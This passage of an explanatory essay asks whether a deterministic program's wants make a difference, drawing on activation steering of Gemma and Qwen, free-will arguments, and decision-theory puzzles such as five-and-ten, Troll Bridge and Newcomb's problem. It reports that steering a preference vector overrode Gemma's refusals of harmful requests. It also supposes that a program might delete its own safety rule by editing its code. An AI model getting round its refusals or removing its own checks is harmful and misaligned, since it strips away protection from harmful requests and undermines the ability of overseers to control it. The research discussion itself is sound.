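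They then changed the activations directly, a method called steering. While Gemma was reading a pair of tasks, they added a multiple of the preference vector to its activations for one task and subtracted the same amount for the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time with the strongest push against it and about 99% of the time with the strongest push in its favour. These pushes were 6% of the typical size of the activations, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering also worked when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and when Gemma was playing any of six other characters.

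This experiment is the closest anyone has come to writing a new number into the robot's register. By the difference-making test, something that the vector changes is a cause of Gemma's choices. It is less clear whether that something is a preference or, say, a general signal of approval. The same probe also distinguishes true statements from false ones, which has little to do with which tasks a model would like to do. Gilg and colleagues considered whether the vector only tracks if a task fits the character Gemma has been told to play. They argue that it doesn't, partly because steering can make Gemma choose tasks that its character would reject.

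Steering also overrode Gemma's refusals of harmful requests and made the evil character more evil, so the vector affects more than Gemma's preferences in paired choices.

The same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences even better. Either Qwen's choices don't depend on what the probe measures, or Gilg and colleagues changed it in the wrong way. They suggest the cause may be Qwen's design, which sends each piece of text through only some of the model's parts.

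Other studies also found that the best layer for reading a preference may not be the best layer for changing it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe at layer 26 distinguished a model's short-term orientation from its long-term orientation with 99.2% accuracy, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. For Gemma, the probe generalised best at layer 32 and steering worked best at layer 23. If an edit fails at a layer where a probe works well, that is therefore only weak evidence that the preference has no effects.

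Steering can also change which source a model relies on. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a Qwen model based its answer on the second of two documents 51.5% of the time. Steering in one direction raised this to 74.7%, steering in the other lowered it to 32.2%, and a random direction left it almost unchanged. The effect was much weaker in a Gemma model, where steering changed the source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

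A preference can have effects without being a want. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a model had to give a number between 1 and 30, and increasing the activation of a single neuron changed its answer from 17 to 15. "Preference" here means only that the model gives some acceptable answers a higher probability than others. A tendency to answer 17 has effects, but a model can have that tendency without representing any outcome as something to bring about.

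The preferences that Gilg and colleagues changed are closer to wants, but they concern which task to do next. Zhou and Ackerman's rankings concern events in the world, and a model can act on those only by connecting the quality of its essay with the survival of the pandas. The results are therefore compatible, since a model's preferences could control which task it picks without affecting how hard it works for a distant reward. A combined experiment could test this by steering the preference vector on the words that describe the sponsor's outcome and checking whether the essays improve.

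## What it means that a deterministic machine could have acted otherwise

An engineer can make a language model choose differently by changing its activations. If she reruns it unchanged with the same text and seed, it makes the same choice every time. This is roughly what people mean when they say that a deterministic machine could never have acted otherwise, which is the second premise of the argument that its wants affect nothing. Whether the premise is true depends on what "could" means, and philosophers and computer scientists have given the word several different meanings.

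### The consequence argument

The best-known case for the premise is the consequence argument. *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975) presents it with a human example. If a judge raises his hand at a certain moment, a criminal will be spared execution. Nobody is pressuring the judge, and after thinking it over calmly, he keeps his hand down. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised it.

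He restates claims about ability as claims about which propositions someone can make false, without trying to analyse "could". For example, to say that a man could have reached Chicago by midnight is to say that he could have made false the proposition that he didn't reach Chicago by midnight. This wording connects abilities with determinism, which is a thesis about which propositions follow from which.

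To apply the argument to the corridor robot, suppose it is in cell 3 with 6 in its register, and moves right. Let *P*₀ describe the complete state of the robot and its corridor when an engineer switched the robot on. Let *L* state the code, and let *P* describe their complete state just after the move, with the robot in cell 4.

1. If the robot is deterministic, *P*₀ and *L* together entail *P*.
2. If the robot had gone left, *P* would be false.
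3. So if the robot could have gone left, it could have made *P* false.
4. If it could have made *P* false, and *P*₀ and *L* together entail *P*, it could have made the combination of *P*₀ and *L* false.
5. If it could have made that combination false, it could have made *L* false.
6. It could not have made *L* false.
7. Therefore, if the robot is deterministic, it could not have gone left.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Step 4 relies on the rule that whatever is enough to make a conclusion false is enough to make the premises that entail it false. Step 5 relies on our inability to change the past. Van Inwagen illustrates it with the combined claim that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He can make this claim false only if he can visit Alaska, because he can't change the Armada's defeat.

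Step 6 needs the most defence. Van Inwagen imagines a physicist who could build a machine that sends protons at twice the speed of light, but who never builds it because it would cost too much. Nothing ever travels faster than light in this story, but "nothing travels faster than light" still isn't a law, because someone could have refuted it. In general, if anyone can make a proposition false, it isn't a law of physics.

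The robot's code isn't a law in this sense, since a faulty chip could make the robot deviate from it. A stricter version of the argument would treat the code as part of the robot's initial state and let *L* stand for the laws of physics. If those laws are deterministic, the argument still holds.

### Lewis's reply

The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1981 that step 6 is ambiguous. Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, explains his reply by distinguishing two abilities:

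- A strong ability is an ability to do something that would itself break a law of nature, or would cause something else to break one.
- A weak ability is an ability to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken, but not by the act or its effects.

Throwing a stone faster than light would take a strong ability, and Lewis agrees that nobody has one. He thinks that raising a hand takes only a weak ability. To work out what would have happened if the judge had raised his hand, Lewis considers the possible world most like ours in which the judge raises it. That world matches ours until just before the crucial moment. Then a tiny event happens that our laws don't allow, such as a few extra neurons firing, which Lewis calls a divergence miracle. From then on, everything follows our laws again. The judge's hand goes up because of the miracle, so raising it can't have caused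 the miracle.

Lewis accepts step 6 as a denial of strong abilities but not of weak ones, and the conclusion does not follow if only strong abilities are denied.

In the robot's case, the code plays the part of the laws. Just before the step, the 6 in the register would change to 0, contrary to the code. The program would then follow the code exactly, computing distances of 2, 4 and 3 and sending the robot left.

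Van Inwagen objected that Lewis gives ordinary people the ability to perform miracles. Graham (2017) defends Lewis in *Thinking about Free Will*, a review of van Inwagen's essays, arguing that performing a miracle means making one happen, and that a weak ability isn't an ability to do that. In Graham's example, Alice has a button in front of her and no desire to press it. She doesn't press it, but she says that she was able to, and that if she had pressed it, then just beforehand she would have wanted to. So she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the recent past would have been slightly different, but nobody would call this a power to change the past.

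Graham expects van Inwagen to answer that Alice was not able to press the button, because she had no desire to. This fits van Inwagen's view that people are rarely able to do anything other than what they do. But it makes the consequence argument less interesting, because if he is right, people would have little ability to do otherwise even if determinism were false.

Beebee has a better objection to Lewis. Suppose she is at an auction and decides not to raise her hand for a final bid. In the nearest world where she does bid, the divergence miracle might be her deciding to bid. Deciding is something she does, so she would have the strong ability that Lewis says nobody has. Similarly, the register might still hold 6 and the program might compute 4, 2 and 3 as usual, but then select "left". The selection itself would break the code. Nothing in Lewis's theory guarantees that the break comes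 earlier.

In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee traces the trouble to two views of what laws are. If laws are only very general regularities, it isn't strange that people can do things that would have made the regularities different, but then there is no reason to forbid strong abilities. If laws constrain what happens, they rule out weak abilities as well. Beebee's proposed repair is a broadly conditional account of abilities. On the simplest such account, someone was able to do something if she would have done it had she chosen to. The usual objection is that in a deterministic world she wasn't able to choose it.

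Lewis later outlined another approach, which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss. Someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer". The wall at the end of the corridor is an obvious candidate. It is less obvious whether the 6 in the register is an obstacle to going left, and the old dispute could easily start again over that question.

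### Can, but won't

A robot designer needs a sense of "can" that doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. McCarthy (2000) provides one by treating a machine and its surroundings as a set of connected deterministic parts. To find what one part can do, we disconnect its outgoing wires and put signals on them ourselves. The part can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would bring it about.

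McCarthy's example has three counters that all start at 0. The first counter sends the second a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, and the second adds up what it receives. The second counter goes from 0 to 2 and never decreases, so it never shows 1. If the first counter had sent a 1 at the first step, the second would have shown 1. So the first counter can make the second show 1 but won't. The third counter can't, because whatever it sends, the 2 from the first counter takes the second past 1.

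If we disconnect the corridor robot's program from the motors and drive them by hand, the robot will roll left from cell 3. The program can therefore send it left from there, but won't while the register holds 6. In cell 6, no signal will move the robot further right, so the program can't send it right. If we say that a deterministic machine can only ever do what it does, we can no longer express this useful difference between the two cells.

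Whether a machine or a person could have acted otherwise depends on where we cut its connection to the world. If we cut a person's connection at the joints, he counts as able to jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over. If we cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, he no longer counts as able to do that, but he does count as able to ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned. McCarthy suggests a further cut at an imaginary "organ of will". He would then count as unable to dial the President's secret phone number, because he doesn't know it.

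One could keep narrowing what he can do until it includes only what he actually does. McCarthy thinks this sense of "can" would be superfluous, but van Inwagen's conclusion leaves everyone in a deterministic world with only this sense.

### A branching theory inside a deterministic rule

In his later paper on simple deterministic free will, McCarthy describes how a machine can use alternatives in making a choice. He writes the theory in situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions and their results. Result(*e*, *s*) is the situation that follows if event *e* occurs in situation *s*. This function says what would follow from each event but not which event occurs, so on its own it describes a future with branches. A second expression picks out a branch:

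Occurs(*e*, *s*) → Next(*s*) = Result(*e*, *s*).

If *e* occurs in *s*, the next situation is the one that *e* leads to. McCarthy then adds a rule for which action an agent performs, here with two actions to choose from:

Occurs(Does(*actor*, Choose(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*)), *s*)

Choose(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if Prefers(*actor*, Result(*a*₁, *s*), Result(*a*₂, *s*)), and otherwise *a*₂.

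The agent takes whichever action leads to the situation it prefers. This rule makes the theory deterministic, but the rule can't be applied without the theory's branching part.

His example is "greedy John", who is in situation *S*₀ and has two possible actions:

- Result(*A*₁, *S*₀) = *S*₁, where John's wealth is $2 million.
- Result(*A*₂, *S*₀) = *S*₂, where John's wealth is $1 million.
- John prefers any situation in which he has more money.

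It follows that John prefers *S*₁ to *S*₂, so Choose gives *A*₁, and the theory implies Occurs(Does(John, *A*₁), *S*₀). *S*₂ never happens, but without the line about *A*₂, John would have nothing to compare *A*₁ with. If John were an ascetic who preferred less money, the two Result lines would stay the same and he would do *A*₂.

McCarthy reconciles this with determinism, under which the world can have only one future, by saying that the results an agent computes belong to a simplified space of situations it uses for deciding, and are not full states of the world. *S*₀ might include the two offers on John's desk, but it leaves out the exact state of his brain, which (if determinism is true) fixes the offer he will take.

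The corridor robot fits the theory if we allow three actions. Result gives the cell each move leads to, and the robot prefers cells closer to the number in its register. The twin that looks up its moves in a table doesn't fit, because it never represents the result of a move.

McCarthy thinks that experiments could show whether an animal chooses in this way. He imagines an ape with a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize then bounces off six baffles and goes to either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, which gives 64 possible settings. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, it would probably be predicting the bounces rather than remembering which way to push.

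McCarthy calls this a simple kind of free will and invites readers who object to call it imitation free will. An incompatibilist will object, because the branches are in John's theory of the world and the formulas don't imply that the world itself has them.

### "Could" as a planner's label

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky accepts that the branches are in the agent's representation and uses this to explain why people believe in open futures. Some of the earliest AI programs were planners, which search for a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. One method keeps a collection of states the program has found a way to reach. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. The program treats its own basic actions as available from the start, since otherwise it would have nothing to search through.

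A planner in the corridor robot would begin with cell 3. After one round its collection would contain cells 2, 3 and 4, after two rounds cells 1 to 5, and after three rounds all seven. Cell 0 would be in the collection even with 6 in the register, because the search for reachable cells doesn't depend on the goal.

Yudkowsky thinks human brains do something similar, and that the label "reachable" feels from the inside like "I could do that". On his account, this feeling is compatible with determinism, because "I could" is short for "I could, if I wanted". People may see a contradiction because they take determinism to mean that all actions but one are impossible. In Yudkowsky's sense, a man who doesn't want to die could step off a cliff, even if it is physically impossible that he will. People also use "could" to mean that something has at least a small probability, as in "I could have a heart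 attack at any time", and it is easy to confuse the two meanings.

He also argues that a decision program can't save effort by directly producing the only action it is ever going to produce. It has to suppose that it takes each of several actions, work out what would follow, and compare the results. In cell 3, the robot computes the distances 4 and 3 for moves it will not make, and without those numbers it couldn't tell that 2 was the smallest. (A program that can read its own code, and might prove what it will do before it has finished comparing, raises a further problem.)

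This claim is clearly right about programs that select by comparing outcomes, but it is too strong as a claim about all programs, since the twin with the table goes directly to its move. It also answers the complaint that a deterministic machine only pretends to consider alternatives, because a program that compares outcomes arrives at its move by making the comparison.

There is also a reason to leave the causes of the choice out of the comparison. Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* gives the example of Jack, who can take a £2 bus or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be silly to advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be immensely rich. The same mistake would leave the corridor robot with no basis for choosing between its moves. Suppose it calculated that if it went left, its register would have to hold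 0, so going left would leave it 2 cells from its goal. Going right with 6 in the register also leaves it 2 cells from its goal, so the two moves would tie.

Schwarz would design a robot to treat its own commands as interventions that have effects but no causes. This is a fiction, because the commands do have causes, but it stops the robot from choosing an action for the sake of a different past. He suspects that evolution built people in roughly this way. If so, people would feel that their choices were open whether or not determinism was true, so the feeling would not be evidence against determinism.

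Yudkowsky's conclusion that possibility is in the mind is true of the planner's label "reachable", but whether that label is correct depends on what would happen if the program sent the command. The engineer can find this out by driving the motors herself. If the robot's wheels have jammed so that they only turn one way, the planner may still label cell 2 reachable, and the label will be wrong.

### Agential possibility

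List holds that an agent's alternatives are real, but that they exist at the level of psychology, not physics. He rejects the suggestion that they are only imagined, because people would then always be mistaken when they deliberate as if they had more than one option. He also doesn't want to reduce "could have done otherwise" to a claim about what would have happened if the agent had tried.

A psychological state is coarser than a physical one. Many different patterns of neural activity could realise the same desire for chocolate and the same belief that there is some in the kitchen. If some of those patterns lead to one action and others to another, the psychological state doesn't determine what happens next, even though each physical state does. List calls an action agentially possible if the agent's psychological state leaves it open.

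The original corridor robot is too simple to show this, so suppose its register can also hold a symbol that means "either end". In cell 3, left and right are then equally good, and the program breaks the tie by checking whether a counter of clock ticks is even or odd. The counter doesn't represent anything the robot wants or believes, so it belongs only to the robot's physical state.

| Psychological state | Physical state | Next move |
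|---|---|---|
| in cell 3, wants either end | counter even | left |
| in cell 3, wants either end | counter odd | right |
| in cell 3, wants cell 6 | counter even | right |
| in cell 3, wants cell 6 | counter odd | right |

Each row has exactly one next move, so the machine is deterministic. But the description "in cell 3, wants either end" is compatible with going either left or right.

A natural objection is that this openness is just ignorance, since anyone who reads the counter knows which way the robot will go. Kokko (2023) makes this objection in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, arguing that if only one thing can happen next, calling other things possible reflects the limits of our knowledge. List replies that whether a psychological state determines the next one is a question about psychological states, so the counter is irrelevant to it. He adds that there may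 be no lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

List is right that the openness doesn't come from ignorance. An engineer who knows everything about the robot will still agree that its psychological state is compatible with both moves. But a vague enough description leaves almost anything open. "The robot is somewhere in the corridor" is also compatible with both moves, and nobody would conclude from it that the robot has a choice. So List needs a reason to treat psychological descriptions as special, and his is that the best theories of human behaviour represent people as choosing among several options. That is a reasonable argument about people, but we don't need such a theory to explain a robot with two or three numbers in its memory. The possibility that the levels go down endlessly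 doesn't help much either, because a chip has a lower level that fixes the move, whatever lies below it.

Kokko's other objection is that this kind of openness can reduce control. It does no harm when the robot wants to reach either end. But if the counter could also send the robot left when it wanted cell 6, the robot would have more agential possibilities and be worse at getting what it wanted. Kokko puts this in terms of reasons-responsiveness, the ability to act on the reasons one has. If someone sees that A is better than B, but seeing this doesn't determine that she will choose A, she may choose B.

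List replies that an agent can have several options without choosing among them at random. He and Wlodek Rabinowicz add that a free action must be one the agent endorses. They discuss Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other". On their reading, Luther could have recanted but could not have endorsed doing so.

Kokko asks whether Luther, given everything he endorsed, might still have recanted. If so, he was lucky that he didn't. If not, his psychological state, including what he endorsed, did determine his choice. Kokko accepts the second answer and amends List's theory so that the set of options must be open, but a choice function that reflects the agent's reasons may pick one of them deterministically. He points out that models in decision theory already work this way, listing the options and then predicting which one the agent will take.

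The last two rows of the robot's table support Kokko, because only one move is left once the state includes a want for cell 6. His amendment has the same structure as McCarthy's formulas, in which Result gives the options and Choose selects one. Under the amendment, the robot has three options in cell 3, but only in a description that leaves out what the robot wants. Kokko admits that this won't satisfy an incompatibilist.

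### Alternatives and difference-making

If the incompatibilists are right, the robot could not have gone left in any sense that matters for free will. That does not settle whether the 6 in its register made a difference. The table compares four machines, each of which is in cell 3, has 6 in its register and goes right. It assumes that radioactive decay is not deterministic.

| Machine | Could it have gone left with the whole past fixed? | Would 0 in the register have made a difference? |
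|---|---|---|
| Corridor robot | no | yes |
| Clockwork car that always goes right, with an unconnected register | no | no |
| Robot steered by radioactive decay, with an unconnected register | yes | no |
| Corridor robot in which decay reverses one move in ten | yes | yes, it would probably have gone left |

Whether a machine's wants have effects doesn't settle whether its future is open, or vice versa, because all four combinations are possible. For example, the robot steered by radioactive decay has the kind of open future that determinism rules out, but the 6 stored as the strength of its want has no effect on what it does.

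The consequence argument holds the 6 fixed along with the rest of the past, whereas the difference-making test changes the 6. Alternatives may well be necessary for moral responsibility or for agency. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, still maintains that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they were able, on some occasion, to act otherwise, and Helen Steward argues that agency itself requires some indeterminism. But van Inwagen's argument about the judge doesn't imply that the judge's deliberation had no effect on his hand.

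His argument even relies on a counterfactual about a deterministic world, since its second step is a claim about what would have been the case if the judge had raised his hand. So someone who accepts the consequence argument can't also object that a deterministic world has no facts about what would have happened if things had been different.

A cause doesn't have to be something that anyone could have changed. The moon causes tides, and nobody could have removed it. So the 6 in the register can be a cause of the robot's movement even if the engineer was bound to type it and was no more able to act otherwise than the robot. She can also put the robot back in cell 3 tomorrow, type 0, and watch it go left. Even if she was always going to type 0, the two runs differ only in the register, and the robot ends up at opposite ends of the corridor.

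## How a deterministic program works out what its own choice would bring about

The engineer can compare two runs of the robot because she is outside it and can change its register between them. A program choosing its next action has to make the comparison from the inside, before it acts. To serve its wants, it has to work out what would follow from each available action, even though only one of those actions is consistent with its code. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, admit that it seems ill-defined to ask what would happen if such a program selected a different action, but a program that selects actions by their results has to answer that question.

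The corridor robot can easily work out what each move would bring about, because its distance formula accepts any number as the move. Nothing in the calculation refers to the program itself, so the robot never infers that it will go right and therefore cannot go left. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares agents of this kind to someone playing a video game, who can work out how each button would change the picture without having to think about himself.

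A program that reads its own source code and treats itself as part of the world it is reasoning about can deduce its own output like any other fact. It then has no outside input through which to change the world. *Controlling Constant Programs* models the world, including the agent, as a program that takes no input, which makes it puzzling how anything could control the result.

The corridor robot treats its action as a plain input. Benson-Tilsen (2014) says in *UDT with known search order* that this approach gives correct answers when the payoff depends only on what the program does. But suppose an identical robot starts in the next corridor with the same number in its register. If the first robot varies only its own motor command, it will consider a future in which it goes left and its copy goes right, which can't happen while both are working properly. To notice this, the robot has to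 reason about what its program outputs wherever that program is running.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. Let *A* be the program's output and *U* its payoff. The program has the source code of the world, which pays 5 if *A* = 5 and 10 if *A* = 10, and it also has its own source code, which is as follows:

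1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if *A* = 5 then *U* = *x*, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = *y*".
2. On finding a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

With this method, the program takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though the method looks sensible and one would expect the program to take the $10.

Part of the explanation is that, in logic, "if *p* then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, so it is true whenever *p* is false. If the program outputs 5, then "if *A* = 10 then *U* = 0" is true, and so is "if *A* = 10 then *U* = 1,000,000". Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

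The rest of the explanation uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The notation □*P* means "*P* is provable". According to Löb's theorem, if such a system proves □*P* → *P* (if *P* is provable, then *P* is true), then it also proves *P*.

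Now let *P* be the statement "if *A* = 5 then *U* = 5, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = 0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. Then the program eventually finds a proof of it and outputs 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The program doesn't output 10, so the second half of *P* is vacuously true.
5. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
6. The formal system can prove step 5 from the two source codes. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *P*.
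7. So the program finds a proof of *P* and outputs 5.

Every statement the program has proved is true. It rejects the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and that statement is true only because the program rejects the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help. The program's want for money still affects what it does, since comparing 5 with 0 makes it output 5. Its mistake is to use a logical "if" where it needs a counterfactual. If an engineer replaced its output with 10, the payoff would be $10.

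Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't avoid the difficulty. A program that is certain it won't take the $10 would calculate the probability of a payoff, given that it does, as

P(*U* | *A* = 10) = P(*U* and *A* = 10) / P(*A* = 10) = 0/0,

which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making 5 the output that a proof triggers. A more even-handed program would look for a proof about each action and take the better one, and it might do well or badly depending on which proofs it found first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 in this simple world. But misleading proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer as the world gets more complicated, so in a complicated world the program may find them first. Benson-Tilsen points out that the argument also requires the program to know a lot about its own search order, because it has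 to infer from the existence of a particular proof that it *will* find that proof.

Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that we don't understand what a decision-maker is doing when it considers an action it won't take. They aren't predicting that advanced AI systems will pass up money, and people take the $10 without difficulty.

### Remedies and their limits

Vladimir Slepnev suggested a remedy in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). His program looks for proofs of statements of the form "if *A* = *a* then *U* = *u*", up to a fixed length, and takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. Suppose the program could prove that it won't take the $10. Since anything follows from a false assumption, it could also prove that taking the $10 would pay a million. It would then take the $10, and its formal system would have proved something false. So if the system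 is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, and the length limit leaves room for the extra step, the program never finds a proof that it won't take the $10. It can therefore have its complete source code and still compare all its actions without contradiction.

A reader asked what this adds to the simpler method of replacing the agent with a constant wherever it appears in the world's code, running the code with each constant, and choosing the one with the best result. Slepnev conceded that it adds little, except that his program would detect if the world also contained a different piece of code that provably gave the same output as the agent, as with the robot in the next corridor.

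In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev criticised his own length limit as a magic constant that nothing in the world's code determines, and replaced it with a rule due to Vladimir Nesov. Before considering any payoffs, the program checks whether its formal system proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. A sound system can't prove this about any action, because the program would then make it false. The system also can't prove two different payoffs for one action, because that would prove that the program doesn't take the action. So each action has at most one provable payoff, and the program can compare them safely.

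This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe". Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of programs that know their search order, a strategy equivalent to it is the only one that guarantees the best payoff. He still found it unsatisfactory, because the program deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. Slepnev's version also relies on a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always report whether a proof exists, which no computer can do.

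A different approach is to make the program occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what the action does. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the program would learn the wrong thing. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft may go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a policy of stealing. It also isn't enough for the program to be unsure what it will do. A program that almost always turns left might calculate that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and then avoid turning right because damaged programs do badly.

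*Troll Bridge* explains a worse problem with the chicken rule, using results by Sam Eisenstat. A program gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying off it. If the program crosses while its formal system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. The program takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Suppose it can prove that crossing pays −10, and it crosses anyway. It must also have proved that crossing pays 10 or 0, so its system is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing pays −10, and the program stays off a bridge that it could have crossed safely.

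A program that weighs probabilities and uses a version of the chicken rule also refuses to cross when the troll punishes it for crossing because of that rule. A program that acts only on proofs is perhaps right to be cautious, since it can't prove that its own system is consistent. But the program that weighs probabilities refuses even if the loss from the explosion would be only 0.000001. One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because a program that had proved it was safe to cross would have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply was that we have to work out where a chess move leads before we can call it mad, rather than assume from the start that only a mad player would make it.

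*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) notes that a program whose beliefs follow logic only loosely might escape the argument by luck, but it would then make worse decisions if someone improved its logic. Another idea was to tell real counterfactuals from vacuous ones by the length of their proofs, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this gives the wrong answer.

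One can also go back to treating the program's output as set from outside. A reader of *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* agreed that its proposal solves the five-and-ten problem, but objected that it does so in basically this way. The proposal might therefore fail on the problems that first led people to search for proofs.

### Two attempts at a general method

Soares and Fallenstein looked for a definition of the best available action that also works when the world contains copies of the program. In their main example, two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

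Causal decision theory, the standard approach, evaluates an action by what it would cause, for example by treating the action as an intervention in a causal diagram. Neither program's move causes the other's, so each program assigns a fixed probability *p* to the other cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and get 1, although both would have got 2 if their shared code had produced "cooperate".

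The graphical attempt adds a node to the diagram for the output of the shared algorithm, with arrows to both moves. Setting this node to "cooperate" gives 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the program cooperates. But nobody knows how to draw such a diagram from a description of the world. The program would have to recognise its own algorithm even when it is written in another programming language. It would also have to represent an opponent that makes the same move as the program 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. It also isn't clear what else should change with the node, such as the move of an agent that acts on a rough model of the program without running any of its code.

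One attempt uses proof search instead of a diagram. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action for which it can prove "if I output this, I get that outcome". In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, it finds no proof that either move gives a payoff of 3, because the two moves always match. It then proves that cooperating gives 2, and cooperates. The program needs no separate step to locate its copy, because that is part of the proof.

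This method also needs a halting oracle, and it can fail when chance affects the outcome or when other agents are searching for proofs about the program. More worryingly, it can fail when it evaluates another program's options. Suppose that outputs of High, Medium and Low would pay 3, 2 and 1, and that the other program always outputs Low. Because this program provably doesn't output Medium, it is vacuously provable that outputting Medium would pay 3. If the method considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium. When the program being evaluated runs the method itself, this error disappears and the program gets the best outcome that any output provably leads to. Soares and Fallenstein were still unsure whether a satisfactory general method exists.

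### Later progress

Löb's theorem can also help programs make good choices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find the proof it needs and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The proof is self-fulfilling, as in the five-and-ten problem, but the result is better. Andrew Critch showed that this works without an oracle, for programs that search only proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough. Researchers have since checked proofs of this kind by computer. How high the limit must be was still an open problem in September 2026.

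Levine also describes logical induction, which gives a program degrees of confidence in statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved, including statements about what programs will do. It treats each statement as a stock whose price is the program's confidence in it, and sets prices so that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits. This is more realistic than assuming that a program knows everything its code implies. But according to *Troll Bridge*, such a program might cross the bridge safely for a long time, then discover the argument and stop.

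*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and constructs two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious recent theory, and comes from a team led by Google researchers. It describes agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Such an agent starts out uncertain about itself and can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates with an exact copy. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into a kind of equilibrium if the true world, including the agent, is among the possibilities they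 consider, and they construct idealised agents that meet this condition. This is progress on predicting copies, but an agent that predicts itself may still reject an action for a circular reason, because the probabilistic version of *Troll Bridge* applies to evidential reasoning.

### Drescher's choice machines

The computer scientist Gary Drescher defends the idea of mechanical choice in *Good and Real* (2006). He defines choice as a process that examines what would be the case if the agent took this or that action, and then selects one according to the agent's preferences about the results. The corridor robot is a choice machine by this definition. Clark's review of the book (2006) quotes Drescher's answer to the objection that a determined choice isn't real, which is that we might as well say a motor exerts no force because its motion was predetermined.

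Drescher also claims that an action can serve a want through a link that isn't causal. In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he considers a property that a past state of the universe has if and only if the laws of physics lead from it to his right hand being up a billion years later. If the universe is deterministic and he wants its state a billion years ago to have had this property, he only has to raise his hand now. Doing so neither changes the past nor causes it. But if he kept his hand down because he can't change the past, he would miss a chance to get what he wants.

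Leslie (1991) earlier called this sort of link "quasi-causing". If someone has an exact double in the other half of the universe and wants a bird killed there, he can throw a stone at the corresponding place here, because his double will do the same.

A more practical example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

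| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take one box receive an average of 1,000,000*p* dollars, and people who take both receive an average of 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000 dollars. At 90% accuracy, those averages are $900,000 and $101,000. Taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could be in a similar position with programmers who know its inner workings.

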